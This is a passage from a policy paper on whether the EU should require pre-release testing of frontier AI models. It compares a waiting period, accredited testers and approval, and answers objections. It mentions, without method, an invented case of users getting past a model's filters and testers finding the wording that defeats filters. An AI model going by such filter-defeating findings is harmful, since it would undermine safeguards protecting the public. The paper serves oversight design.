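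| Design | Change in the law | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Notification only | None | Present staff |
| Waiting period with access for testers | An amendment that sets the length of the wait, the access and the grounds for extending it | About 60 official testers |
| Testing by accredited bodies | An amendment to bind every provider; the Code could cover signatories | About 60 testers outside government, plus officials to accredit and check them |
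| Approval before release | An amendment with a standard for acceptable risk, deadlines and a right of appeal | About 60 official testers, plus staff to write and defend a decision on every model |

A waiting period would require changing the Act, because Article 52 lets a provider release a model without waiting for a reply. There is a precedent in EU merger control, where companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and normally wait 25 working days for its first decision. If the Commission misses the deadline, the companies can go ahead with the merger.

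A 30-day wait before release might have helped the invented company from the earlier examples. It released its model on 1 July 2027, customers were getting past its filters by September, and the Office's testers confirmed the weakness in December. Under the proposal, the company would have given official testers the model and its filters on 1 June. They might have found the weakness that month, when fixing it would have affected no customers. They could also have missed it, because thousands of users will try more tricks in a summer than two dozen testers can in a month.

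Accredited bodies would spread the work and could draw on private expertise, but companies would choose and pay them. An evaluator known to be strict could lose business to a more lenient one, so officials would have to repeat some of the tests. The Commission could also assign evaluators to companies, which would remove the incentive to be lenient but make the system more complicated.

**Approval before release** would in theory give the public the strongest protection, but the Commission would need a standard for refusing a model. Aviation has such a standard for aircraft. According to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, EU rules for large aircraft require any failure that could destroy the plane to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate this probability from the known failure rates of an aircraft's parts.

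A language model has no parts comparable to an airliner's, so testers mostly have to rely on trying it out. If a safeguard holds in all of 100 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing by tests alone that the rate was below one in a billion would take about three billion attempts without a failure, and attackers would keep inventing new methods. An approval system for AI would therefore need a much lower standard and should not promise the public anything close to an airliner's safety.

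Martino Lena raises the related difficulty that additional experts still grade models against standards the providers have set. This is a serious problem for approval, where the grade decides whether the model can be sold. It matters less for a waiting period, because the testers would only have to report what they found, and the Commission would then decide whether it had grounds to use its existing powers.

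The waiting period looks like the best next step. It would give officials time to act on a serious finding without requiring them to certify that any model is safe. The Commission could try a weaker version first by revising the Code so that signatories send their Model Reports and give testers access a month before release. This would not require amending the law, though Meta and the Chinese developers could ignore it. The designs here that depend on a release would still miss models that stay inside a company, so they would not replace clearer rules on internal use.

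### Objections and replies

Leading models now stay ahead for only a few months, so waiting a month for official testing would use up a substantial part of a model's most profitable period. Much of the wait could overlap with work the company has to do anyway, such as testing its filters and writing its Model Report. A fixed deadline would limit the delay if the Office were slow. The wait should apply only to new models and major increases in capability, because companies update their products too often for officials to test each version.

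Delay can also harm safety, because people who fix security flaws need access, before attackers have something similar, to a model that can find those flaws. One possible solution, based on the Commission's planned blueprint, is to let hospitals, power companies and security firms that meet the blueprint's criteria use the model during the wait. Each exception would increase the risk of theft or misuse, so the group would have to stay fairly small.

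The effect of testing on European competitiveness depends on which companies it would burden. The Record reports that no frontier laboratory has its headquarters in the EU, so testing would mostly burden foreign companies. But Mistral has models above the compute threshold and, as a small company, would be affected more by a delay than Google would. European firms that build on American models would also get them later than their competitors abroad. The open letter's signatories argue that their measures would benefit European companies, but they mainly want existing duties enforced, so their argument doesn't apply to a compulsory wait.

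The hardest objection to answer is that companies could withhold their products. A company could launch a model in the United States on 1 June and in Europe a month later, or never. Europeans would lose a useful product without gaining much protection, because a criminal in another country could still use the model to attack a European hospital. The EU's roughly 450 million potential customers give it some leverage, but that leverage is weakest for models that a company already restricts to selected partners, as was the case with Mythos.

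Testing before release would work much better if other large markets required it at the same time. Virkkunen is seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk, and the Commission hopes that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections will make agreement easier. Until then, the EU could at least accept tests by trusted foreign institutes, so that companies would not have to repeat them for every government.

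Official testers would also learn things that criminals and competitors would pay for, such as unpatched flaws in widely used software and the wording that defeats a model's filters. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who see these findings before the company fixes the problem. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the company's own machines and sharing only their conclusions with other officials. The discussions between Anthropic and ENISA suggest that such terms take time to settle, so the EU should agree on them well before the first deadline begins to run.

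Finally, the EU lacks the staff to do the work. The roughly 40 people in the AI safety unit already have other duties, and LaCasse cites a Politico report that officials in the Office considered it understaffed. A law that immediately required 60 testers would lead to long queues or superficial tests. Companies would blame the law for the queues, and superficial tests would give the public false confidence.

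The shortage is a stronger reason to prepare now than to abandon the idea. The evaluation capacity is due in 2027, and an amendment would also take time. Even the Digital Omnibus, which was unusually quick, took about seven months from proposal to final approval. The Commission could use that time to hire people and run trial evaluations of models already on the market. It could then base the length of the wait on how long a useful test takes.
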